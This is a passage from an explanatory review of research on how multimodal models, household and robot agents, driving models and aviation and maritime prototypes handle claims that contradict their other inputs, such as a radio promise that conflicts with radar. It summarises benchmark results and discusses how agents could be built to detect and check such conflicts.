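| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 0.1% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

The two strongest models did well, but the smaller models from the same companies usually picked the photograph without reporting the conflict. This matters for a vessel or car that runs a small model on board to save time or power.

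The high scores may also depend on the list of options. Piao and colleagues left such lists out of Tri-PvP because an option to report a conflict would prompt models to report one. There, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged the conflict, or listed all three inputs without choosing, in at most 11.6% of cases. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with CLASH. Still, a designer would be wise to make the agent give every claim a label, such as "agrees", "conflicts" or "too early to tell", in a required field rather than rely on it to raise contradictions unprompted.

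*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between representation and action, in which a model can register a mismatch internally and still answer as if there were none. Similarly, when given the altered videos, Qwen2.5-Omni registered sounds that it left out of its descriptions.

A model can also report a mismatch correctly by luck. *Senses Wide Shut* tested for this by using a language model to judge whether the reasons models gave for their answers were true. Under one prompt, Qwen3-Omni gave a right answer for a wrong reason only 1.9% of the time, while the other models did so 4.9% to 33.2% of the time. Their better scores under that prompt came partly from a bias the prompt created. An agent that reports "the radar contradicts the call" should therefore also give the bearing and the time, so that a person or another program can check them.

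An agent that notices a contradiction must still decide what to believe. Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *C3PO*, built about 3,400 tests from video, audio, images and text, some of which contain deliberate contradictions. In one task, which closely resembles the ship's problem, a video shows what caused an event while a confident voice blames something else. Ten models averaged only 5.5% on this task.

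The same models averaged 61.6% on a task in which the speaker says that some of the evidence is only illustrative. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 33% and 92% for these two tasks, so the gap is more reliable than the scores themselves.) The easier task also includes a still image, a third source that can settle disagreements between the voice and the video. Mukherjee and colleagues credit both the disclaimer and the image, but the comparison can't separate their effects because the easier task has both. A mistaken officer won't supply a disclaimer, so the ship's agent would have to find a third source itself.

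Across all tasks, in between 86% and 95% of failures, the model relied on one input and ignored the rest. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73.2%, compared with 88.6% for people. It may have had an advantage, because a related Gemini model wrote the tests.

Even a perfect score on the task with the misleading voice wouldn't prove good judgement. The video in that task is always correct, so a model could succeed by always believing what it sees. Trusting the instruments in the same way would have failed on Aeroperú Flight 603, where the altimeters were wrong.

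### What training can and can't repair

Popordanoska and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) can quickly improve a model's ability to detect conflicts. After fine-tuning on about 15,000 examples they had prepared, LLaVA-1.5-7b went from detecting almost no conflicts to detecting 77%.

But every photograph in the test has a false caption, so a model that always reported a conflict would get a perfect score. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm when the inputs agree. Suppose 5 of every 100 radio calls contradict the radar, and an agent detects 77% of these but raises an alarm on 10% of the other calls. It would give about 4 correct warnings and between 9 and 10 false ones.

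Billa's attempted fix had a more obvious side effect. He fine-tuned Ultravox on conflicts over numbers and adjectives, then tested it on conflicts over times and negations. Training the core language model reduced how often Ultravox followed the wrong transcript from 49.4% to 25.5%. Training only the part that feeds sound into the language model raised the rate to 75.9%.

The successful version also became much worse at understanding speech: its accuracy with only the recording fell from 80.1% to 56.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The model may have learned to detect a mismatch and then pick whichever answer the transcript didn't support. That would work with two options, but a ship's officer could mean many different things. After training, the model followed the wrong transcript only 7.6% of the time in English, but still did so about half the time in Chinese,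 Japanese and Arabic.

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, address the cause suggested by the helicopter video, that pictures and sounds usually agree in training. A model trained on a video of a cello playing can answer "Is there a cello sound?" from the picture and still be rewarded. Ma and Lin therefore take two videos with different answers to the same question and make all four combinations of picture and sound. They label each combination according to whichever of the two the question is about.

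The four combinations also provide a way to measure the bias. Let A be the average change in the model's preference between the two answers when only the sound changes, and V the average change when only the picture changes. For a question about sound, the picture's share of the effect is

V / (A + V),

using the sizes of the changes without their signs. A model that listens properly scores 0. Before the repair, models scored close to 0.5, so the picture affected their answers about as much as the sound did.

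The training reduced this share by 59.9%. This is a large improvement, but a share of 0.5 would still be about 0.2 after training. When inputs conflicted, the trained models' answers to questions about sound followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often.

The method also can't teach a model to decide which source is right, because the question always specifies the source, as in "What did the officer say?" or "What does the radar show?" When a question depends on both the picture and the sound, such as "Is she keeping her promise?", Ma and Lin leave out the mismatched combinations because those combinations have no known correct answer.

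Piao and colleagues tried to reduce the bias without training. They ran Gemma 4 twice, once with all the inputs and once with only the audio and the question, and shifted its choice of words towards the second run. In the version where every input was a statement, the rate at which it followed the image fell from 74.9% to 38.8%, and the rate at which it acknowledged the conflict or declined to choose rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. But in all four versions it also followed the text more often, by 2.2 to 13.5 percentage points, so the correction had partly moved the bias to the text.

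### From the laboratory to a radio call

These tests leave out several things that a radio call involves, including the speaker's motives and track record. Nobody in Billa's recordings gains anything if the model believes them, and the misleading voice in C3PO has no history of honest or false statements. A ship's agent can ask whether the officer would have made the same promise anyway, but these tests give a model no way to practise that.

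The tests also give the model all its evidence at once. Even the video tests show the whole clip before asking a single question. In the crossing example, a steady bearing after 2 minutes was still compatible with an honest promise. A model that had learned from CLASH to report every mismatch might call this a conflict too soon, because its training examples included no promises that could still be kept.

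These scores count every wrong answer equally, but on the ship, holding course by mistake is far worse than turning by mistake. The tests also give the model no way to request more information. Its closest option is "Cannot answer", which ends the test, whereas the ship keeps moving while its agent is undecided.

Some of the findings should still apply to an agent that listens to the radio. Models that understood each input well on its own often failed to use it when another input disagreed, whether the inputs were text, speech, natural sounds or pictures. Testing an agent's hearing and radar processing separately would therefore not be enough. The order of the inputs also affected every model that Li and colleagues tested. A designer can check for both problems by pairing recorded radio calls with radar tracks that contradict them and presenting each pair in both orders.

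It is much less certain which input an agent would favour. None of these studies used radar tracks or the clipped, noisy speech of marine radio. Many of the models tested are small, and developers have since replaced several of the larger ones, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the percentages may be out of date.

Billa's control suggests a way to avoid part of the problem. If separate programs turn the radio call and the radar track into text, the agent only has to compare two texts, which Gemini and GPT-4o did far more reliably. However, the speech-recognition program may make mistakes. Whisper got the key word wrong in 6.7% of Billa's recordings. Even if all of those errors led to wrong answers, Gemini would have been wrong about 8% of the time, roughly half its error rate when it processed the audio directly. Radio noise would make the transcription less accurate, but it would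 probably also make the model worse at processing the audio directly.

Converting every input to text doesn't always remove the effect of order. In Billa's control, swapping the two transcripts changed the results by no more than 0.3%. But when Li and colleagues gave smaller models two contradictory descriptions and no image, swapping the descriptions produced shifts in the answers ranging from 11 points in one direction to 56 in the other.

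## Tests on robots, household agents and driving models

When a model that controls a robot or a car relies on the wrong input, it can move an arm towards the wrong object or drive into a pedestrian, whereas the same mistake in the laboratory tests only produced a wrong answer. Researchers therefore measure what these agents do, including whether they check doubtful claims and whether they stop before causing damage.

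### Checking a correction before acting on it

In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent should handle corrections that may be wrong. For example, a household robot is about to search for a saltshaker when its owner, who may have misremembered, says, "The saltshaker is in cabinet 2." The tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions of the rooms and types commands.

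The researchers interrupted the agent at 162 points near the start of its tasks. For each point they prepared a true correction and a false one that differed only in the location named. They wrote each correction in a neutral, a doubtful and an authoritative style, for a total of 972. The agent hadn't yet seen the object, so it couldn't tell from its observations whether a correction was true. It could accept the correction, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker to clarify.

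In the saltshaker example, the agent goes to cabinet 2 and opens it. The simulator lists a glass bottle and a plate, so the agent rejects the claim. Cheng and colleagues compared their method, GAVA, with several simpler policies.

| Policy | True corrections | False corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Accepts all | Accepts all |
| Always reject | Rejects all | Rejects all |
| Accept if the agent can reach the place | Accepts all | Accepts all |
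| Look, but never count an absence as evidence | Accepts all | Leaves all unresolved |
| Always look | Accepts all | Rejects all |
| GAVA | Accepts all | Rejects all |

GAVA's perfect score isn't surprising, because the simulator always gives a complete and truthful list of what is in a place. The failures are more informative. An agent that checks only whether it can carry out a suggestion doesn't learn whether the suggestion is true. An agent that treats only what it sees as evidence, and never what is missing, can't catch a false claim, so on the ship it would ignore the missing turn.

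Looking also has a cost. In a second set of runs, Cheng and colleagues charged the agent 1 unit for each action, 1.75 for a question, and 6 for wrongly accepting or rejecting a correction. If p is the probability that the correction is true, accepting it without looking has an expected cost of 6(1 − p) and rejecting it has an expected cost of 6p. If looking costs c, it beats guessing when

c < 6 × min(p, 1 − p).

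Looking at an open shelf takes one action, so it is worthwhile if p is between about 0.17 and 0.83. Looking inside a closed cupboard takes two, which narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.67.

Whether the agent should ask instead depends on how reliable the speaker is. If the speaker always answers correctly, asking costs 1.75, less than opening a cupboard. But suppose the speaker gives a usable answer only 70% of the time, and 10% of those answers are wrong. With p at 0.5, the expected cost of asking is then 1.75 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 6, or about 3.07. Guessing costs slightly less, at 3, so the agent should open the cupboard.

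With unreliable speakers and p starting at 0.5, GAVA chose to look in 306 of 340 cases and made no wrong decisions. A version that assumed every answer was correct made wrong decisions in 7.6% of cases. Its total cost was also higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Cheng and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

The agent then set p from records of where objects usually are. If the records put saltshakers in the named place nine times and never in the alternative place, p is (9 + 1)/(9 + 0 + 2), or 0.91, and the agent accepts without looking. Using the records saved about half a unit per case, but the agent made four wrong decisions in 340 cases and another four in a second set of 308. An agent that relied on the records alone, without looking or asking, made 32 wrong decisions in the second set. A version that could ask but not look did as well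 as the full method, within the margin of error, so the study doesn't establish that looking is better than asking.

The records probably help less outside the test. The agent knew both locations in each pair, whereas a robot that hears a single claim doesn't know the alternative. GAVA also follows fixed rules and receives each claim in a standard form, so the authoritative wording could not influence it, though such wording might influence a language model.

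The agent finished every task with every method, so mistakes only added steps. Unlike the other ship, the saltshaker also stays in place while the agent looks for it.

### Why a failed task doesn't show that a robot noticed

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a typed instruction directly into movements. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight of these models on instructions with false premises in simulated tabletop tasks. Some instructions contradicted themselves or named an object that wasn't there. Others misdescribed where something was or asked for something physically impossible. The benchmark gave each of the 1,413 instructions both with and without a warning to check the premises first, for a total of 2,826 tasks.

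Each false-premise task had a valid version with the same scene and starting position. All eight models completed the original task less often when the premise was false, by 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points. OpenVLA had the largest drop. It may have been the best at noticing the problem, or it may have tried to do the task anyway and failed, which Hou and colleagues call "Failed Persistence".

To look for it, they compared the robot's movements in the two runs whenever a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the false one. The table shows five of the eight models. "Approach" is how far the arm moved towards the original object in the failed run, as a share of how far it did in the successful run.

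| Model | Success with valid premise | Same task completed despite false premise | Approach in failed runs | Reduction in movement in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 37.0% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 17.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 19.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 32.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 19.2% |

A robot that noticed the problem and stopped at once would have an approach near zero and a reduction near 100%, but OpenVLA still covered more than two thirds of the usual approach. The paths were also similar over the first 20 actions, with the models' average similarity scores in failed runs ranging from 0.65 to 0.85. A score of 0.65 corresponds to paths only about 4 centimetres apart.

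These are averages over very different failures, and in some of them the robot may have given up. The models also had no way to refuse in words, so they could only show doubt by moving less or moving elsewhere. Carrying on isn't always a mistake, either. If someone asks for the bowl to the left of the plate and the only bowl is on the right, most people would hand over that bowl.

Warning the models to check the premises didn't reliably help. No model improved on all four measures of movement. The warning lowered π0-FAST's completion rate by 20.8 percentage points on tasks with false premises, but by 38.8 points on valid tasks. OpenVLA's rate fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points, respectively.

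A robot might carry on because it barely uses the words in its instruction. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make short movements, such as lowering an object or moving it left. They then kept the instruction the same and changed the image, with 100 cases for each condition.

| Image | Moved in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The one that belongs with the instruction | 98% |
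| None | 63% |
| Same scene, from a different instruction | 66% |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

With the conflicting image, the model moved against a correct instruction about two thirds of the time, compared with the half expected if it had picked one of the two directions at random. This error is the opposite of trusting a false instruction, and it resembles the preference for pictures in several laboratory tests. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the training data, in which one sentence may accompany hundreds of images, so a model can learn to act mostly on the images.

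The same habit could explain some of the results from Hou and colleagues. A robot asked for an absent object may reach for the usual one because it recognises the scene, not because it relies on the instruction as evidence that the object is there. Their results can't separate the two explanations. A designer needs to know which one applies, because training a robot to give more weight to instructions would help if it ignores them but make the problem worse if it already relies on them too much.

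Lin and colleagues tried this kind of training on about 33,000 short movements with instructions but no images. Combined with ordinary training data, this pretraining raised success on physical robots by up to 45 percentage points over a model without it. But the robots were tested on ordinary manipulation tasks, so the gain doesn't show that they became better at recognising a wrong instruction.

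### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

An agent can also receive the right evidence and fail to use it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household agent that reads that there is a knife on the table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and goes searching. They call the cause belief inertia.

They collected 100 cases from ALFWorld in which trained agents had overlooked an observation like this. They then asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three moments and compared its scores for "yes" and "no". To remove any general tendency towards one answer, they subtracted the difference in scores for the same question asked without any history.

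Before its last action, the agent had no strong belief either way. After choosing the action, but before seeing the result, it strongly believed something wrong. The new observation contradicted this belief but changed it only slightly, so on average it remained wrong.

When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the household to the agent's history, its belief changed and it succeeded more often. This suggests that the agent could reason well enough once it had the right belief. But the description may have included more than the overlooked observation, and the extra information could account for some of the improvement. The measurements also can't be used to estimate how often belief inertia occurs, because they chose 100 cases in which the agent had neglected what it observed.

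The proposed remedy has the agent write down what it expects to happen, compare this with what it observes, and then rewrite its summary of the situation. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the best of the trained models improved from 70.8% to 79.1%. The larger DeepSeek V3.2, which only received new instructions, improved from 47.6% to 49.8%. When it was told to reflect several times instead, it wrote more but scored only 46.3%. Comparing observations with expectations therefore seems to help more than extra thinking, though the margin is small.

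In Wang and colleagues' formula, the model already has the new observation when it writes down what it expected, so that observation could influence the prediction. The ship's agent can avoid this by recording, as soon as the officer makes her promise, how far it expects the bearing to shift.

The household agents formed their wrong beliefs on their own, whereas Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, planted a false belief by telling agents about a batch of ore that had never existed. Five agents hauled ore and drew water in a simulated mining settlement, and all five were told about the batch. The message and its timing were the same in every run. Only the agents' trust in the source differed, and the researchers set that in advance.

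| Agents' setting | What they did with the false message | Futile attempts per run, in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Believed it | 837 to 961 |
| No trust check | Believed it | 884 to 992 |
| Distrusting | Rejected it | 0 |

Each run lasted a simulated week. The agents that believed the message kept trying to act on the nonexistent ore. The simulation checked each attempt against the true state of the settlement and rejected all 5,455, so the false belief wasted the agents' time but never changed the official record.

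The researchers' trust setting clearly decided whether the message affected behaviour. The figure of about 900 is harder to interpret, because these agents were fixed programs that couldn't learn from a refusal. In another experiment in the same settlement, the fixed programs retried a reserved resource about 40 times, while agents run by a language model gave up after one to three refusals. A language model might have abandoned the nonexistent ore much sooner, but Marsden and colleagues didn't test that.

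The experiment also shows the benefit of distrust but not the harm, because the distrusting agents never received a true message from the source that they could wrongly reject.

At sea, nothing reliably blocks a manoeuvre based on a false promise. A designer could add a separate program that overrides the agent when the radar track shows an impending collision. But that program would need accurate sensors, whereas the settlement's software always had the correct information.

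### Dangerous instructions and late warnings

An instruction to speed up is harmless on an empty road but dangerous when a pedestrian is crossing, so a list of forbidden phrases wouldn't solve the problem. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 150 simulated routes for *SafeDriveVLA*. On each one, the car received an unsafe instruction as a hazard appeared, such as "increase the speed to 15 m/s" when someone stepped into the road.

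The researchers labelled each moment of expert driving by whether the driver followed the navigation signal immediately, followed it cautiously or overrode it. The model then had to produce one of these labels before choosing a movement. They also added a world model, a program that predicts how the scene would develop if the car obeyed the instruction strictly.

The table compares their system with SimLingo, an earlier driving model, and with their own model before the two additions.

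| System | Collisions | Traffic violations | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, set to follow instructions | 166 | 57 | 12.7% |
| SimLingo, standard | 66 | 60 | 36.7% |
| SimLingo, set to put safety first | 60 | 61 | 38.0% |
| Own model, neither addition | 46 | 47 | 45.3% |
| Own model with labels | 40 | 10 | 70.5% |
| Own model with labels and world model | 38 | 9 | 67.3% |

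Collisions fell from 46 to 38, or about 17%, in Xie and colleagues' own model. This is a better before-and-after comparison than the fall from 60 to 38 that they highlight, which compares two different systems. Traffic violations fell much more, and nearly all of that reduction came from the labels.

A car that ignored every instruction would also do well on these routes. The researchers therefore tested their models on 210 routes without traffic, where the car should have followed every instruction. Their original model correctly carried out 55.1% of the instructions to turn, change lane or follow the road. The labels raised this to 59.8%, and the world model to 83.0%. The predictions seem to help mainly by showing when it is safe to follow an instruction.

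The finished system was worse at following speed instructions. On the empty roads, it missed the requested speed by an average of 4.28 metres per second, compared with 2.62 for the model without either addition. Some of the unsafe instructions were orders to speed up, so part of the safety gain may have come from this general inaccuracy rather than from detecting that an instruction was unsafe.

It is also unclear how many of the remaining 38 collisions the unsafe instructions caused, because Xie and colleagues don't report results for the same 150 routes without those instructions. The system's success rate was 68.6% on the 220 routes of the standard test with ordinary navigation, almost the same as with unsafe instructions. Many of the failures may therefore have been ordinary driving errors.

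In one run, the car was instructed to stay in its lane and hold 8 metres per second, ignoring everything else. It followed the instruction until it detected an obstacle, then braked and steered around it in time. It had no way to ask anyone what to do. The Waymo in Austin did ask about the school bus, but it received a wrong answer and acted on it.

An agent that detects a danger may also have to warn people. *See Something, Say Something* (Oza, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a physical robot that patrolled corridors and a kitchen in more than 60 runs. A language model scored each hazard from 0 to 10, and the score determined the message.

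| Score | Message | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Calm inquiry, no alarm | People nearby |
| 5–7 | Alert with an alarm | People nearby and remote staff |
| 8–10 | Urgent warning with an alarm | People nearby, remote staff and a coordination system |

The same knife got a low score in the kitchen and a high one in a corridor. The robot identified hazards correctly 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a version that judged each object without its surroundings. If each version had 60 runs, the difference is only six runs, which could easily be due to chance.

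The paper also reports "82% trust", based on bystanders who watched the robot and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Oza and colleagues don't say how many people took part or how they turned the ratings into a percentage. The bystanders didn't have to respond to the hazard, so the figure can't show whether the warnings made anyone act faster. It also doesn't show that the robot deserved their trust. A separate 82% in the paper is the share of cases in which the tone and type of message matched what the researchers expected.

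The robot took about 12 seconds on average to produce a message. A different model took 5 seconds but was worse at telling a toy gun from a real one. A car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 96 metres in 12 seconds, so this system would be too slow for most road hazards.

Its scale also measures the severity of the hazard rather than the robot's uncertainty about it. The robot asks calmly when it rates the hazard as minor, but the ship's agent most needs to ask when the danger may be serious and the evidence is unclear.

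### Does the agent notice, check and stop in time?

The studies measured different things, so the table compares what each agent did and not how well it scored.

| Agent | Does it notice? | Does it check? | Does it stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes, once it has looked | Looks or asks when this costs less than guessing | Nothing in the test is urgent |
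| Robot models (Hou and colleagues) | Often no visible sign | Has no way to ask | Often keeps moving towards the target |
| Small robot model (Lin and colleagues) | No, it mostly follows the image | No | Not tested |
| Household agents (Wang and colleagues) | Not in the 100 selected cases | Yes, after the remedy adds a comparison | Nothing in the test is urgent |
| Trusting settlement agents (Marsden and colleagues) | No | No | No, the simulation has to block them |
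| Driving model (Xie and colleagues) | Often | Predicts what obeying would do, but can't ask | Often, with 38 collisions on 150 routes |
| Patrolling robot (Oza and colleagues) | Detects hazards, but nobody makes claims to it | No | Warns after about 12 seconds |

Agents did better when designers made the comparison a separate step before acting. GAVA has to classify a claim as supported, contradicted or unknown, the driving model has to choose a label, and the household agents had to compare an expectation with an observation. A general warning to check the premises helped the robot models much less. The studies differ too much to prove that the separate step caused the improvement, but it is easy to add to an agent that receives information by radio.

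Nearly all of this evidence comes from typed text and simulation. Lin and colleagues used physical robots for ordinary tasks but not for reporting on the conflicting images. The patrolling robot worked in a real building and spoke aloud, but it didn't have to judge anything people told it. None of the studies tested a spoken claim, so the agents never had to deal with a misheard word, a noisy channel or uncertainty about who was speaking.

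A test for the ship could borrow from several of these designs. The agent would hear the same promise in two simulated encounters, one in which the other ship turns and one in which it doesn't. Researchers would record when the agent begins to turn away, because an agent that waits until minute 8 has much less room than one that acts at minute 4, even though both have noticed the broken promise. They would also need to count unnecessary turns when the officer keeps her word, because otherwise an agent that turned away after every radio call would get a perfect score.

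## Prototypes that compare radio speech with vessel and aircraft tracks

The robots and cars in those tests received typed instructions. A few research groups have built software that processes radio calls instead, and some of it compares them with the movement of ships or aircraft. Nearly all of these prototypes have run only in simulation or on recordings.

### A copilot that checks promises at sea

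*Active Maritime Copilot for Ambiguity and Risk-Driven Decisions* (2026), a five-page paper from a March conference on human-robot interaction, addresses almost exactly the problem in the crossing example. It presents software for detecting when a ship's movements contradict what its officer says, such as when the officer promises to give way but the ship maintains speed. The software compares navigational dialogue with live data on the ships' motion using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to a language model's prompt.

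A human supervisor sees the result as a colour. Green means "verified". Yellow means "ambiguous", in which case the software displays its evidence and prompts the supervisor to clarify the situation. The supervisor therefore has to study the details only when there is doubt.

A check like this can easily go wrong, because a ship that has promised to give way can turn instead of slowing down. In the crossing example, the other ship passes safely astern at an unchanged 12.7 knots if it turns 30 degrees in time. The software therefore needs to account for every movement that would keep the promise before it checks for a contradiction.

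It also matters when the display turns green. With the probabilities used earlier, the chance that the officer will turn is 0.85 when she promises to, and rises to about 0.99 if the radar shows a turn by minute 2. A display that is green in both cases would hide this difference. The display should also be able to go back to yellow, since the tanker's pilot and master in the Hjeltefjord briefly thought that the frigate was turning.

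The yellow state resembles the explainable mismatch in the earlier grading, except that the software asks its supervisor rather than the other ship. The abstract does not describe a state for conflicts that leave no time to ask. In the crossing example, the display could reasonably turn yellow at minute 2, but the agent should start turning at minute 4 whether or not the supervisor has answered. A designer could add a countdown to the yellow state, after which the ship turns unless the supervisor objects.

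Yellow states could also keep the supervisor very busy. By the earlier estimate, about 40 of every 100 promises would show no turn by minute 2. If one person supervises 12 ships in a crowded strait and each ship receives a promise every 10 minutes, there would be about five yellow states every 10 minutes. At 90 seconds each, they would take more than 7 of those minutes.

The evidence that the copilot helps is very preliminary. It comes from a 2D simulation with 13 participants, and the abstract describes it only as "initial evidence" that the approach may reduce mental workload and support appropriate trust when ambiguity is high. A group this small can't settle either question. For example, if the copilot made no difference and each person was equally likely to find the work easier or harder with it, a split of at least 10 to 3 in either direction would still occur about 9% of the time.

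Trust is appropriate when it matches how reliable the software is. To test this, researchers need some cases in which the green state is wrong. Otherwise, someone who accepts every green state without thinking will appear to trust the software the right amount.

In the exploratory study *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), experienced mariners supervised an automatic collision-avoidance system that explained why it preferred its manoeuvre to an alternative. The explanations were valuable in complex encounters with several ships but could increase workload in simpler ones. This gives some support for showing evidence only when there is doubt, although the mariners were judging the system's own plans, not another officer's promise.

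### What a radio call adds to a track

About 92% of US airports have no control tower. Pilots near them announce their positions and intentions on a shared radio frequency, usually in abbreviated form. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these calls help predict where an aircraft will be 2 minutes later. It uses radio audio and aircraft tracks recorded at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport.

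Their software works in four steps:

1. A speech-recognition model transcribes the call.
2. A language model identifies the aircraft from a list of those nearby, with their types, distances and directions. It needs the list because a pilot may say only "Skyhawk".
3. The language model reduces the call to a label, such as landing on a particular runway or leaving to the north. If the pilot hasn't called for 10 minutes, the label is "unknown".
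4. A neural network combines the label with the last 11 seconds of the track and predicts the aircraft's position.

The prediction is a set of possible places with probabilities attached:

p(position | track, call) = Σ πₖ N(μₖ, Σₖ).

Each of the 15 terms is a Gaussian distribution centred on a position μₖ, with a spread Σₖ and a weight πₖ. An aircraft flying parallel to the runway might be about to land or to leave the area, so its track can lead the network to centre Gaussians on several positions. A radio call lets the network give more weight to one of them.

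With the background information, the software correctly identified the speaker in 94.8% of 250 calls and the intention in 82.8%. Without it, the figures were 63.6% and 32.8%. About a third of the words in the transcripts were still wrong, but most of these errors evidently didn't change the meaning.

The table shows the prediction errors for a week of complete recordings. TrajAirNet is an earlier model that uses tracks and wind data but no radio calls. The two middle figures come from adding the reported increases in error to the full model's error.

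| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| TrajAirNet | 1.39 km |
| New model, trained without calls | About 1.08 km |
| New model, with calls shuffled at random | About 0.65 km |
| New model, with the correct calls | 0.49 km |

The calls therefore seem to account for about two thirds of the improvement over TrajAirNet, and the new model's design for the rest. But the model did better with shuffled calls than the separately trained version did with no calls, which is odd if the benefit comes from the content of each call. This is possibly because aircraft at a single airport often use the same runway and have similar intentions, so a shuffled label may still be correct.

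Another comparison suggests a smaller benefit. The full model's error was 0.58 km when the label was "unknown" and 0.48 km when it was known. The estimated reduction in error from a call therefore ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 km, depending on the comparison. GooDFlight, another model that uses only tracks, has lower reported errors than the new model on two other sets of recordings, with 0.40 km against 0.71 km on one and 0.48 km against 0.69 km on the other. Sangeetha and colleagues couldn't rerun GooDFlight because its code isn't public, but they suggest that adding calls might improve it too.

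All of these errors are also lower than an agent trying to avoid a collision would face, because each model made 10 predictions and the researchers counted only the one closest to where the aircraft went. The agent wouldn't know in advance which prediction that was.

### When a helpful call is false

Sangeetha and colleagues didn't test deliberately false calls. Their closest test was shuffling the labels, which added 0.16 km to the average error. An average can hide much larger errors in the few cases where a false call sends the prediction to the wrong place.

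A model trained mostly on honest calls learns to rely on them. Suppose an aircraft's track suggests it is equally likely to land or leave to the south, and 98% of pilots who announce a landing then land. After such a call, the model puts the chance of leaving at 2%. If the pilot leaves anyway, an agent that used the prediction could already be in the aircraft's way. Without the call, the agent would have allowed for both possibilities.

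The same model could help detect false calls if the agent ran it both with and without the call, though Sangeetha and colleagues didn't build such a detector. If the aircraft turns south, which the model gave a probability of 0.50 without the call and 0.02 with it, the 25-fold difference is a good reason to stop relying on the call. The agent could make this comparison at every new position instead of waiting for the full 2 minutes.

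Many of the agent's alarms would come from software errors. The language model mislabelled the intention in about 17 of every 100 calls. If a third of these errors produced an apparent contradiction and one call in 100 was false, there would be nearly six spurious contradictions for each real one. The agent should therefore check the transcript and the speaker's identity before it treats the pilot's call as suspect.

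Recordings like these pair calls with later movements, so they could also provide the kind of speaker error rate that the ship example had to assume. If 5 of 250 pilots did something other than what they announced, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.6%. That rate would apply only to small aircraft at one airport.

### Half Moon Bay: judging danger without tracks

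*Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports Using Large Language Models* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to review flights after they end. The system gives a language model the radio transcript, weather, aircraft tracks and an aviation chart, and prompts it to judge whether the situation was dangerous. However, the study's scored test left out the tracks.

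For the scored test, the researchers created 100 scenarios at Half Moon Bay Airport in California. A program chose the aircraft, their movements and the type of hazard, and GPT-4o wrote the radio calls. People with flying experience checked the results. The researchers kept six scenarios as examples for the models and tested six models on the other 94, of which 63 were dangerous. The models received only the transcript and the weather.

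The table reports macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies dangerous and normal situations. A perfect score is 1. Each row gives the model's best result from six ways of prompting it.

| Model | Score | Dangers missed, out of 63 | False alarms, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.964 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.952 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.931 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.931 | 6 | 0 |
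| Mistral-7B | 0.898 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.867 | 0 | 10 |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest score but was the only model to miss no dangers. On these scenarios, it would be a better choice than Qwen if missing a danger were more than eight times as bad as raising a false alarm. Dangerous situations are far rarer in real traffic, though. If 10 of every 1,000 situations were dangerous, Qwen would raise about 64 false alarms and GPT-5.4 about 320, at their measured rates.

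These scores may also be too high because the researchers chose each model's best prompt using the same 94 scenarios. Mistral's score fell to 0.30 when the prompt included six examples and required step-by-step reasoning, which is lower than the score of about 0.40 that a model would get by always answering "danger". In a harder version of the test, Mistral's reasoning often identified the right hazard, but its final answer did not reflect it.

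That harder version asked models to separate warnings, which pilots can still resolve themselves, from hazards, in which a collision or other serious incident is imminent or already happening. An agent needs this distinction to decide whether it still has time to ask. The best score fell to 0.828, and models' accuracy ranged from almost zero to 100% on some types of scenario that depended on how imminent the danger was. Without tracks, the models had to infer distance and timing from phrases such as "half-mile final".

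The researchers also tried the full system on one real recording, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. A pilot flying parallel to the runway said he "will turn base after the traffic on short final", meaning he would wait before turning towards the runway. He announced the turn 40 seconds later, while another aircraft was approaching on a straight path. The model correctly identified that he had failed to give way.

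This is close to a broken promise, but it isn't clear which aircraft he meant by "the traffic". The other pilot also complained on the radio about an aircraft turning in front of them, so a model could have found the problem from the transcript alone, and the example doesn't show that the tracks helped. Darrell and colleagues plan a larger test that includes the tracks.

### AIRHILT: a testbed for voice, cameras and traffic data

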